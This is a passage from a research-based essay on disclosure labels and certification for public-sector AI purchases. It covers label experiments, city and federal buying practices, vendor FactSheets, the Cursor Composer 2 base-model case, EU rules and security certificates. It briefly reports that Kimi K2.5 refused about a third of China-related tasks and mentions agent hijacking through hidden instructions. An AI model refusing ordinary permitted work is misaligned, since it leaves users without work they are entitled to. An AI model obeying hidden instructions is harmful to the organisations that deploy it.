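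The audit line had little effect in either direction. Of 125 people who saw it, 31 wanted to know who the auditors were, and 14 thought audits were standard practice. One was "pretty sure" that somebody had audited any product sold in a shop. An AI vendor that writes only "independently tested" on a label should expect a similarly small effect.

This experiment can't show whether readers distinguished data handling from device security, because Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked about "privacy and security risks" in a single question. Someone who read that the company sells data and concluded that burglars could hack the light bulb would have given the same answer as someone who understood the line. At least one participant confused the two, writing that a label mentioning patches gave "a perception of decreased privacy."

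### Warnings mistaken for protections

The 2023 paper *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* provides better evidence on this point. Before explaining the 15 terms on a device label, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 130 people to define them. For 11 of the 15 terms, at least 74 percent got the meaning right.

Most people misunderstood two terms. "No access control" means the owner can't restrict who uses the device, but 60 percent of people defined it incorrectly, and nearly all of them thought it meant the manufacturer had no control over the device. "Identifiable cloud storage" means the company stores data in a form that identifies a particular person. More than half thought it meant that only they could access the data, by logging in with their identity.

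In both cases, people mistook a warning for a protection. They also confused the two kinds of risk, reading a term about device security as a limit on the company and a term about stored data as a kind of lock. Education made no significant difference to how many terms people defined correctly, so a procurement officer with a degree may well make the same mistakes.

After reading the correct definitions, people reasoned about the two subjects differently. Most explained why they valued better data handling in general terms that could apply to any phone or website, but most talked about the particular speaker or smoke detector when explaining why they valued updates or access control. These free-text answers are modest evidence that poor wording causes much of the confusion.

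Apple's app privacy labels have similar wording problems. Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2021 experiment with these labels in *I would not install an app with this label*, surveying 1,505 people in January 2023. Apple uses "track" to mean following people across other companies' apps and websites, but some readers thought the app was watching what they did on their phone. Others confused "contact info" (their own details) with "contacts" (the people in their address book). Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) also found misunderstandings when they interviewed 24 ordinary iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*

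The labels still had large effects. The odds that a reader would become less willing to install an app were 304 times as high when the app used sensitive information to track people as when it collected no data. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone objects to an app that collects nothing. For a note-taking app, the study's statistical model implies that the "data not collected" label would put off about 5 percent of readers over 35, and the tracking label about 94 percent.

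Unlike the device labels, the app labels affected what people would do more than how much risk they saw. Balash and colleagues suggest that having alternatives matters, since people can easily find another note-taking app. A city with six similar bids also has alternatives, so a label might affect its choice more than it would if the city were tied to one supplier.

Apple's labels cover only data handling, but the researchers again asked about privacy and security risks together. One participant worried that hackers might get at whatever the app stored. The worry is sensible, but the label doesn't cover how well the developer protects the data, so the participant had to guess. Buyers would likewise be left to guess if an AI label had a data line but no deployment line.

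### What a line is worth to a buyer

People often claim to value privacy more than they do when they have to pay for it. To get more honest answers, the 2023 study offered participants discount coupons for a $60 device that would supposedly go on sale soon. A participant might have to choose between $35 off a version with no security updates and $25 off one with automatic updates, so anyone who chose the updates gave up $10. The researchers promised to honor one choice at random, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. (The device didn't exist. They explained this afterwards and paid everyone $10.)

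People would pay about $12 to $13 extra for several improvements, including automatic updates instead of none, a password instead of open access, and stored data that no longer identified them. The margins of error were about $5, so the study's ranking of these improvements means little. People valued better data handling and better device security about equally.

The researchers then showed complete labels to 50 other people, who had all passed a quiz on the terms. They would pay about $34 more for a device with the best label than for one whose maker disclosed nothing, and about $23 more for the device with no information than for one with the worst label. Emami-Naeini and colleagues explain that people assumed an unlabeled device was much like others on the market. A vendor with a poor product is therefore better off disclosing nothing than filling in the label honestly, which is a strong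 argument for making labels compulsory.

Morgner and colleagues studied a much simpler label, which gives only the date when a manufacturer's guarantee of security updates ends and how long the manufacturer will take to provide them. They had 1,466 people in Germany choose repeatedly among imaginary products that differed in seven attributes, including price. They then calculated how much each attribute influenced the choices, as a share of the total for all seven. The update date accounted for 31 percent for a home camera and 20 percent for a weather station, compared with 15 and 17 percent for price.

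In the study's headline result, the date accounts for 8 to 35 percent of the choice, a range across groups of buyers with similar preferences. The lowest and highest figures are both for the weather station. The lowest is from a group that was younger and poorer than the others, saw less security risk, and cared most about price.

The researchers also compared demand for the same camera with and without guaranteed updates. Without them, 6.6 percent of people chose it, compared with 53.4 percent when it came with six years of updates, each within ten days of a reported flaw.

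That is an impressive result for a short label, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers first explained every attribute to participants and quizzed them on it. Prices ranged only from €100 to €160, and a wider range would have made price matter more. The researchers also left out brand names, so the experiment can't show whether an update date would matter more to buyers than a famous name, which is what an AI buyer most needs to know. Morgner and colleagues mention an earlier German study of labels giving a product's expected lifespan, which affected choices less than price and brand did. Since the update label contains nothing about data handling, the experiment also didn't test whether readers can tell the two risks apart.

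*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) compared three types of label on cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearables. They were an A-to-G grade like those on refrigerators, a seal of approval, and an informational label that listed separate facts. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium features.

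A grade is probably the easiest type of label to use. The researchers concluded from research on food and energy labels that grades influence buyers most, while people understand informational labels least. But an AI product with a single grade of C might have a server that leaks data and a well-behaved model, or a secure server and a badly behaved model. The buyer would have to guess which, much as they do with a brand.

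The informational label in this study listed the support period and data sharing side by side, but the researchers always changed the two together. The good version had a long support period and no sharing, and the bad version had a short support period and sharing. The study therefore can't show whether people weigh the two separately, because someone who looked at only one would have made the same choice as someone who weighed both.

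### More confidence, but not always fewer mistakes

Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a label without checking whether it left them with true beliefs. *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet* (Frik, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) checked this by asking each of 855 Android users what they thought one of ten telehealth apps did with data, first after they read its store description and again after they read its privacy label. The researchers then compared the answers with recordings of what the apps had sent over the internet.

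The label made 58 percent of readers more confident that they understood the app's data practices and 9 percent less confident. Their accuracy improved on some points and worsened on others. The share who missed that the app collected financial information fell from 33 to 21 percent, but the share who missed that it collected insurance details rose from 14 to 23 percent.

The most worrying errors were about who received the data. When an app sent data to outside advertising or analytics companies, 59 to 68 percent of people didn't expect it, and the label made no significant difference. People became more confident but no better at naming the recipients, which are the most important part of a data-flow line. Some of these errors may be due to developers, who fill in the labels themselves and don't always do so correctly.

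This finding seems to conflict with that of Johnson and colleagues, who concluded from people's comments that security labels did not create a false sense of security. But comments are weaker evidence than a comparison with recorded data, and the two studies tested different things. People may know that hackers can attack a labeled camera and still be wrong about where an app sends their medical details.

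Adding more lines to a label may not fix this. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, had 500 people use four designs to choose among light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. At first, participants expected the most detailed labels to help them most. After comparing products with the labels, they tended to prefer designs that took less mental effort.

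### From devices to AI models

AI developers already publish something like a label, called a model card, which describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Early cards mainly served readers who knew machine learning. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard, Vig and Rajani studied how nonexperts use them. They interviewed 30 people, including analysts without formal training in machine learning, who worked through ordinary cards and versions that let them try out the model. Interviews like these can show what confuses readers and how a better design might help, but not how many buyers would mistake a fact about hosting for a fact about the model's behavior.

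The device and app experiments didn't measure that either, and their participants were mostly crowdworkers considering cheap gadgets and free apps. A procurement officer has more time, can read the longer layer and can question the vendor. But the officer also has to understand less familiar terms, such as "weights" and "base model," and is buying for other people.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing procurement officers pairs of AI labels that differ in only one line and asking about each risk in a separate question. If changing the listed server location from Beijing to Stockholm also changed the officers' estimates of how often the model refuses to write about Taiwan, they would be confusing data flow with behavior. Putting a well-known brand on half of the labels would show whether people still read the lines when they recognize the name.

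### A sample label for a coding model

The label below is an untested illustration for a derived model that writes software. The products, companies and figures are all invented.

| ExampleCode 2.1 | Made in Sweden by ExampleCode AB from ExampleBase 3, a Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Where your code goes | To our own servers in Sweden. No other company receives it. We delete it after 30 days. |
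| What it can do | Read and change files in one folder that you choose. It can't go online unless a person approves. We will fix security flaws until December 31, 2028. |
| How the model tends to behave | It wrote code with a security flaw in 90 of 500 test tasks. Four rival products did so in 80 to 125. Mentioning Tibet made no clear difference. Example Lab tested version 2.1 in November 2026. |

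The heading names both makers, so the buyer knows which base model to look up in other people's tests, but it doesn't score provenance as a separate risk.

The data line has the most support. Sharing, selling and keeping data were among the topics that influenced people most in the 2021 experiment, and they needed little explanation. The line explicitly rules out other recipients because readers of the medical app labels often missed them. If there were other recipients, the vendor would have to name them. The line also avoids terms like "identifiable," which more than half of participants in the 2023 study misunderstood.

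The deployment line describes actions in ordinary verbs because "no access control" misled even more people. However, the vendor can describe only the product's default settings. If the city later connects the model to its email, the line will be out of date, and someone at the city will have to write a new one.

The update date is the best-tested item on the label, but it doesn't fully carry over to AI. Camera updates mostly fix problems, while a model update can change how the model behaves and make the label's behavior line out of date, so that line names the version. In the 2023 study, 32 percent of people preferred manual updates to automatic ones, often because they wanted to stay in control, and AI buyers have a better reason to want that than smoke detector owners do.

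The behavior line has the least support, because none of the device or app experiments tested a statement about how a product tends to behave. It includes the rivals' results because people who saw the one-month patching figure had nothing to compare it with, and it names the laboratory because people asked who the auditors were. Both choices are guesses based on how people responded to other kinds of lines.

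Behavior is also harder to put on a label than an end date for updates. A vendor can choose the date and keep to it, buyers know that later is better, and anyone can check afterwards whether the updates came. Morgner and colleagues chose update promises because they found no suitable way to show how secure a device is without outside testing. A model's behavior is similarly hard to show. The figure of 90 in 500 is only an estimate that depends on who picked the tasks.

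Many buyers would take even "no clear difference" to mean that there is no difference, while a careful reader would take it to mean that any difference is probably small. With 500 tasks in each condition, the laboratory would miss a real rise from 18 to 25 percent about one time in five.

A vendor that fills in the behavior line honestly could also lose the sale. "A security flaw in 90 of 500 test tasks" looks alarming beside a line that a rival left blank, and people in the 2023 study preferred a device with no information to one with a bad label. The city can remove the rival's advantage by rejecting any bid that leaves the line blank.

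## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

A city can reject a bid that leaves part of the disclosure form blank, but public employees get much of their AI without any bidding. Even when vendors do receive a form, they can fill in every box and reveal very little.

### How cities buy AI

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews conducted between December 2023 and June 2024 with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Five of those cities couldn't develop AI themselves and relied on outside suppliers.

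In a full purchase, the city publishes its requirements and vendors answer in writing. One purchasing specialist showed the researchers how ten colleagues had scored the bids for an earlier technology contract, giving each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. A scorecard like this could include questions about where data goes or how often a model is wrong, but only if someone thinks to add them.

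Many AI purchases bypass the process in which a city would question the vendor. City rules let employees buy things below a certain price without further approval, often with a government purchasing card. These price limits serve as a rough guide to risk, but they work badly for AI because a free chatbot falls below any limit, even when staff paste sensitive files into it. Donated tools can also bypass the process, as can "piggyback" purchases, in which a city adopts a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating the terms.

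Who can stop a purchase depends on the city. In one city, the police and the schools could buy technology without consulting the IT department, which often learned of small purchases only afterwards. Another city sent everything involving a vendor, even gifts, through a central review. In three of the seven cities, IT staff ran a separate AI review that could also cover free tools.

Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors that gave basic facts about their systems only when asked. Ordinary IT reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. Reviewers didn't usually ask whether the product worked as advertised, because reviewers of conventional software tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended. One purchasing specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Another participant's team had bought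 a chatbot without discussing wrong answers with the vendor.

Cities often couldn't find out by trying the product, either, because vendors required a signed contract before giving them access. Once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

These interviews are more than two years old, and the sample leans toward large cities. It probably understates how unprepared city employees feel, since those in smaller cities were more likely to feel unprepared. The first lesson for the social services department is that a disclosure form can't help with a tool that a caseworker signs up for alone.

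### Federal buyers have similar gaps

The US government has far more money and staff than a city, but *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes many of the same problems. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials there and at the Commerce Department. Officials at all five said they had too little access to technical experts such as data scientists. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to score the bids.

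Some vendors have added AI that wasn't in the buyer's requirements. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, for example, the vendor added a customer service chatbot. An agency is unlikely to send an AI questionnaire to a company selling it maintenance software.

To meet its deadlines, a team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI planning tool through an existing contract. That contract limited the terms that could be added, so the team couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

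Agencies also weren't systematically recording what they learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicide risk because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. The department didn't record the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so readers can't infer from them how common such lapses are, but officials at all the selected agencies said they had needed to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

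Two of the programs tested products instead of relying only on what vendors told them. The Defense Department's Maven program, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. GSA ran reliability tests on several AI products before signing multi-year contracts for its government-wide chatbot service. A city could do the same on a smaller scale, with a short paid trial for two bidders.

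### What 39 vendors wrote

The AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors, is one of the most widely used aids in US state and local government for buyers who don't know what to ask. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. Some agencies include it in their formal purchasing requirements, and others use it in early talks. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition.

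In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data, and 22 got the lowest score on evaluation. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. No form got the top score for performance, which required both results and a description of how the vendor had obtained them.

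Some answers could have described almost any product. One vendor said it gathered its training data "with proprietary methods," and another said it used "tens of thousands of images." When asked about their responsible AI policies, many vendors left the space blank, gave a broken link or said the work was still in progress. Asked about performance, one vendor said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a manager, but it doesn't show how many of the faster reports contain errors.

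A test score alone doesn't help a buyer much. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." The maker of an office chatbot reported 79.5 percent precision, with a target of 90. The second product may be better if its maker asked harder questions, but a buyer can't tell from either form. None of the vendors reported results on a public set of test questions, which would have let buyers compare products.

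### Why the answers are so thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors might read their written answers. Public-records laws let anyone request many of the documents a government holds, and one vendor said "everything's FOIAed," referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. The GovAI Coalition also keeps completed forms in a registry, and its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* warns vendors that the coalition may publish their answers. Vendors were particularly reluctant to reveal how they instruct or fine-tune their models.

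Vendors also had a reason to use the registry for advertising. One small company said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet, since the form might be a customer's first contact with its product. Some buyers encouraged this. A city finance specialist didn't want technical details and asked only how the product would solve the problem.

Many vendors also lacked the information. A company that builds a permit-checking tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 sees the model's answers but not its training data. Several vendors said they couldn't answer questions about that data even if they wanted to.

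Fear of competitors doesn't easily explain the missing performance results, because an error rate reveals little about how a product works. Ignorance of the upstream model doesn't explain them either, because a vendor that knows nothing about GPT-4's training can still run 300 permit applications through its own product and count the mistakes. Some vendors may have had poor results to hide, and others may never have run a proper test. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't try to infer vendors' intentions from the forms, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a buyer because a confidentiality agreement can help only if the vendor has results to share.

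### The risk that stays dark

The questions in GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* don't cover the three risks evenly.

| Risk | What the form asks about | What it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow risk | Data protection frameworks and certificates; how often the vendor adds to its training data | Where prompts and files go, who stores them and for how long |
| Deployment risk | Default settings, connections to other software, updates, human corrections, monitoring | What an agent can do without approval; how it handles instructions hidden in a document |
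| Trained-in behavioral risk | Training data, test data, performance, bias, likely errors, outside studies | The name and version of the base model |

The form covers deployment best. For example, it includes questions about whether a customer can stay on the current version when the vendor updates the model, and whether a person can overrule the system's output. A question on robustness covers unusual data but doesn't mention attackers, so a vendor could answer it fully without considering agent hijacking.

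The form's main question about data flow calls for a list of frameworks and certificates, such as SOC 2. A vendor that sends case files to a server in Beijing could list its certificates without mentioning the server. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't score answers about data flow separately, so it isn't clear how many vendors explained their data flow anyway.

One of the study's examples shows how a buyer can miss such a fact. The maker of an AI writing assistant got the top score on training data for explaining that it trained on a sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing identifying details. That explanation also shows where users' text can go. A caseworker who signs up for a free account, which city rules may allow, could be sending residents' information into the vendor's training data, while a colleague on the city's paid contract would not be.

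Buyers ask more questions about trained-in behavior than about either of the other risks, but vendors' answers on training data and performance are the least informative. A city could largely fix the data-flow gap by adding the question "Which companies receive our files, and in which countries?", because any competent vendor knows or can find out the answer. Adding another question about behavior would probably achieve less, because the form already asks for test results and more than half of the vendors didn't give any.

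The form has no separate question about who made the underlying model. Its question on model information requires only a "general description," and one sample answer is "built on an existing open source model." A vendor using Qwen could answer the question by copying that phrase.

### A start to a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should use the FactSheet to start a conversation with a vendor and shouldn't treat it as an assessment of the product. They recommend combining it with outside audits, trials or tests, and advise the coalition not to base a planned quality certification on FactSheet answers alone.

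The evidence against treating a vendor's form as an assessment is strong. The people scoring the forms were specialists, so if they couldn't find enough information to interpret a vendor's claims, a city clerk wouldn't either. Other raters might have scored a few forms differently, but 21 forms would still have had no performance results. The 39 vendors had also chosen to take part in a program about disclosure, so vendors in general may well disclose less in writing, although some of these 39 might say more in private.

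There is much less evidence that the form helps start conversations. The evidence comes mainly from interviews in which vendors and officials described how openness had built trust. One privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but sincere answers because it felt safe with the agency. The study didn't follow any purchases to see whether vague answers led to follow-up questions and then to useful test results. The researchers also worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its activities. This gave them access to people who rarely talk to academics, but those they interviewed were already fairly committed to the project.

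Buyers also need to be able to follow up on a vendor's answers. When one vendor wrote that its product's weak points "totally depend on the use case," the researchers saw a chance for the agency to describe its plans and ask again. An experienced buyer would do that, but the purchasing specialist who didn't know what the risks of AI were might accept the answer. The FactSheet would probably be more useful to nonexpert buyers with a few follow-up questions printed beside each box, such as "How many cases did you test, and who chose them?"

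### Comparing labels with what apps do

Even a complete form contains only the vendor's own statements, and neither study of city purchasing checked whether those statements were true. Researchers have checked the accuracy of the privacy labels that developers write for their own phone apps.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues installed 1,687 iPhone apps from the German App Store, opened each one and recorded what it sent over the internet. At least 276 of the apps, about one in six, transmitted data that their privacy labels didn't declare. The true share of wrong labels was probably higher, because the researchers only opened the apps and would have missed anything sent only after someone logged in or typed something.

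Frik and colleagues, who tested how well people understand labels on telehealth apps, also found labels that didn't match the recorded traffic. The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the Google Play labels of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent. This is weaker evidence because it compares two statements by the same company and doesn't show which is true.

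Vendors can mislabel a product by mistake. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* and found honest errors that both overstated and understated data collection. Some developers misread Apple's definitions, and some didn't know what data the ready-made code in their apps collected. An AI vendor that builds on someone else's model is in much the same position.

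The researchers could do these audits because they controlled the phones the apps ran on. A city can also record what an AI product sends from the city's computers, and may find an undeclared recipient. But with an online service, it will usually see only the traffic to the vendor. It can't see whether the vendor then passes the files to another company, so it has to rely on the contract. The city can also learn almost nothing from recorded traffic about how a model tends to behave.

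### Cursor, Cognition and the base model

In March 2026, a recording of this kind revealed the base model of a popular programming tool. The American company Cursor had launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run" but didn't name the model that training had started from. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and found the model's identifier within hours. Composer 2 was derived from Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

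Moonshot and Cursor have both since confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said so in a March 20 statement congratulating Cursor, reproduced in Willison (2026). Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the open base model and thanked the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush).

Once people asked, Cursor played down the base model's role in Composer 2. Vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. If so, Composer 2 may behave quite differently from its base, Kimi K2.5. But buyers could weigh that argument only after learning that Composer 2 had a base model.

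The omission deprived customers of a clue to the model's behavior. A bank that knew the name could have looked up other people's tests of Kimi K2.5 and asked Cursor whether Composer 2 behaved the same way. Two months later, for example, Booz Allen found that Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of China-related tasks for US agencies. A contractor that had promised a customer not to use Chinese models could also have broken that promise without knowing it. The omission probably didn't hide a flow of data to China, because Moonshot's statement said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, an American hosting company.

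Cognition handled the same decision differently in July. Pan and colleagues named Kimi K2.7 in the second paragraph of the post that launched SWE-1.7, and compared the two models in a table of results. SWE-1.7 passed 42.3 percent of tasks on Cognition's own programming benchmark and the Kimi model passed 30.1 percent, so readers can see roughly how much Cognition's training added. Cursor's launch table compared Composer 2 only with earlier Composer models, so readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from Moonshot's work.

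Cognition also needed to name its base model to show that further training could still greatly improve a model that its maker had already trained heavily. Cursor was presenting itself as a serious AI laboratory, according to VentureBeat, and a Chinese base model made that harder. Two companies are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that buyers shouldn't count on vendors to volunteer the base model's name when it would hurt the sales pitch.

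Disclosure to buyers may improve after a scandal, at least in part. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5's weights, but it lists the data Cursor added in training as undisclosed.

Cognition moved to Kimi K3 in September, according to the research firm Sacra, so a FactSheet that correctly named the company's base model in August would have been out of date within weeks. A buyer needs the vendor to report later changes as well as answer the initial question.

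### What the law makes vendors write down

European law requires more documentation than the FactSheet does, but mostly for readers other than the FactSheet's. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form covers the model's design and size, its license and intended uses, how the maker trained it, where the data came from and how much energy the training used. It also has an entry for any earlier model that the maker modified to produce this one, which the FactSheet lacks.

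Each entry on the form shows who should receive it. Some information goes to "downstream providers," the companies that build the model into their own products. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the rest. A city that buys a finished product usually isn't a downstream provider, so it has no right to see the form. The code encourages model makers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

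This arrangement removes some of the reasons that vendors gave for their thin FactSheets. A company writing for a regulator has less to fear from competitors and little to gain from advertising. Confidentiality might make its answers franker, but it also prevents buyers from seeing them. Kuehnert and colleagues ask whether the EU rules, because they are mandatory, will encourage or discourage openness, and leave the question to future research.

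The Act exempts makers of open models under a free license from supplying this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk." A vendor that builds on a smaller open-weight model may therefore have no official form to consult about that model.

A company that trains an existing model further can become a model provider itself. The Commission's guidelines put the usual threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times the original amount, far above the threshold. It would then have to document its changes for regulators and downstream companies if it offered Composer 2 in the EU, but the rule wouldn't require it to name Kimi in a launch post.

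Buyers get more information about systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that helps decide who receives public benefits. The Act requires their vendors to give customers instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the human oversight it needs. A tool that only drafts letters might fall outside this category, so the social services department could be entitled to accuracy figures for one of its AI products and not for another.

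An AI bill of materials addresses the base-model problem more directly. It is an ingredient list for an AI product, adapted from the lists that software companies use to track the outside code in their programs. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and training data, and CycloneDX also lets a vendor record which earlier models a model descends from. A complete list would have shown that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, but not how Composer 2 behaves. A vendor can also easily leave something off the list.

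Both formats are voluntary. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many digital products to keep a software bill of materials, but they will have to show it only to the authorities, and the requirement doesn't mention base models. A city that wants the list will have to ask for it in the contract, along with a notice whenever the base model changes.

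## The case for certification, and what certificates leave out

A city clerk who gets an ingredient list from a vendor still can't check it. Supporters of certification would have someone else check it. Few elevator passengers understand the brakes, but they ride because an inspector who does has signed a dated certificate. Likewise, a nonexpert buyer wouldn't need to understand a risk in an AI product if a competent body had examined it and the certificate showed what the examination covered.

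Certification also removes one reason that vendors' forms contain so little information. Vendors were reluctant to write down details that competitors might read, but an auditor can study those details in confidence and publish only the verdict. Many buyers can use the same audit, as they can a shared test.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often use SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a shortcut for judging whether a vendor has sound basic practices. The agencies had nothing comparable for a model's behavior, biases or fitness for a particular job, so they had to rely on whatever the vendor chose to write. A buyer who sees certification badges on a vendor's website may not notice that they don't cover these things.

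### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates examine

SOC 2 is technically a report, though many people call it a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls for a particular service, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity." A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

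ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its security risks, decides how to handle them and reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It requires a company to have an AI policy, to assess how its systems could affect people, and to have procedures for testing and monitoring them.

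| | Data-flow risk | Deployment risk | Trained-in behavioral risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Covers how the vendor protects files, within the service and criteria the vendor chose | Covers the vendor's side, such as who can change the service; not what the buyer lets an agent do | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Covers how the vendor manages the security of information | Covers the vendor's side | Not covered |
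| ISO/IEC 42001 | Covers mainly how the vendor manages data used to build and run AI | Covers whether the vendor plans for monitoring and human oversight | Covers whether the vendor assesses and tests behavior; sets no pass mark |

All three cover how an organization works, and none sets a standard for the model itself. Suppose a vendor tests its summary tool every month, finds that it leaves out a diagnosis in one file in 50, records the result and accepts it. An auditor could still certify that vendor under ISO/IEC 42001, because the vendor has assessed the risk and decided how to handle it. A competitor without a certificate might sell a tool that fails once in 5,000 files. The first vendor could also switch to a different base model next week and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedures.

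The certificate still has some value. Many vendors leave performance results off their FactSheets, but a vendor certified under ISO/IEC 42001 should at least have test records, so a city has good reason to ask for them.

SOC 2 is more helpful on data flow, provided the buyer gets the full report. The badge shows only that an examination took place. The report describes the service the accountants examined and lists any controls that failed. It also usually names the outside companies the service depends on and states whether the accountants examined those companies' controls. A vendor can leave those controls out of the examination, so a report on a small AI company may list no failures and still not cover the firm that hosts the model and receives every prompt. A clerk can look for that firm's name without understanding the rest of the document.

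### Marks made for AI

European buyers will see the CE mark, familiar from toys and phone chargers, on AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. For a system that helps decide who receives public benefits, the Act has the vendor assess its own product without an outside body. The mark then means the vendor has declared that the system meets the law's requirements. Because a false declaration can lead to penalties, the declaration is more reliable than an answer on a voluntary form, but a clerk would be wrong to treat the mark as proof of an outside inspection.

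AI Verify, a testing toolkit from the Singapore government, also relies on companies to test their own systems. It gives them a common set of tests and a report to show customers, but its designers set no pass mark and warn that a tested system may still be unsafe or biased.

AIUC-1, a private American standard for AI agents launched in 2025, comes closer to what a nonexpert buyer needs. Outside testers must attack the agent to look for problems such as leaked data and false answers, and must repeat the tests during the year. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for AI agents. That could make the certificate more credible, since an insurer that pays when a certified agent causes a loss has reason to want strict tests.

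There is little published evidence that buyers use any of these marks, and none of the label experiments on phone apps and connected devices included any of them. Government labels for connected devices have a longer record.

### Singapore's four levels

Since 2020, Singapore has rated connected devices such as routers and cameras with one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets more requirements at each level, but the kind of checking changes only at Level 3.

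| Level | What the maker has to meet | What a laboratory does | Labels by July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, a way to handle reports of flaws, and software updates | Reviews the maker's documents | 148 |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European security standard for connected devices | Reviews the maker's documents | 16 |
| 3 | Also eight requirements on how the maker develops and maintains the product | Also scans the software for known flaws and malware | 2 |
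| 4 | The same requirements as Level 3 | Also tries to break into the device | 10 |

At Levels 1 and 2, the maker sends a declaration and evidence such as screenshots to an approved laboratory. The laboratory and then the agency review the paperwork before the agency awards the label. Nobody has to test the device. The software scan at Level 3 takes three to five working days. At Level 4, the laboratory checks that the device has the protections the maker declared, then spends at least four days trying whatever attacks its staff think might work. The device passes if they find no critical or significant flaw. Under the rules, passing means only that the device can resist common, straightforward attacks.

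In 2022, 93 percent of the labels relied on declarations without device tests, according to the Atlantic Council (2022), a Washington think tank. One reason is that routers must have at least Level 1 to be sold in Singapore, and many makers went no further. The scheme was meant to encourage makers to exceed the minimum, so the think tank called for a review of how well it was working.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had been labelled, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). The ministry judged Level 1 insufficient to protect routers against more sophisticated attacks and plans to make Level 2 compulsory for them by the end of 2027. Level 2 adds requirements on encryption and secure storage, but under the current rules it relies on the maker's declaration, like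 Level 1, and doesn't require a test of the router.

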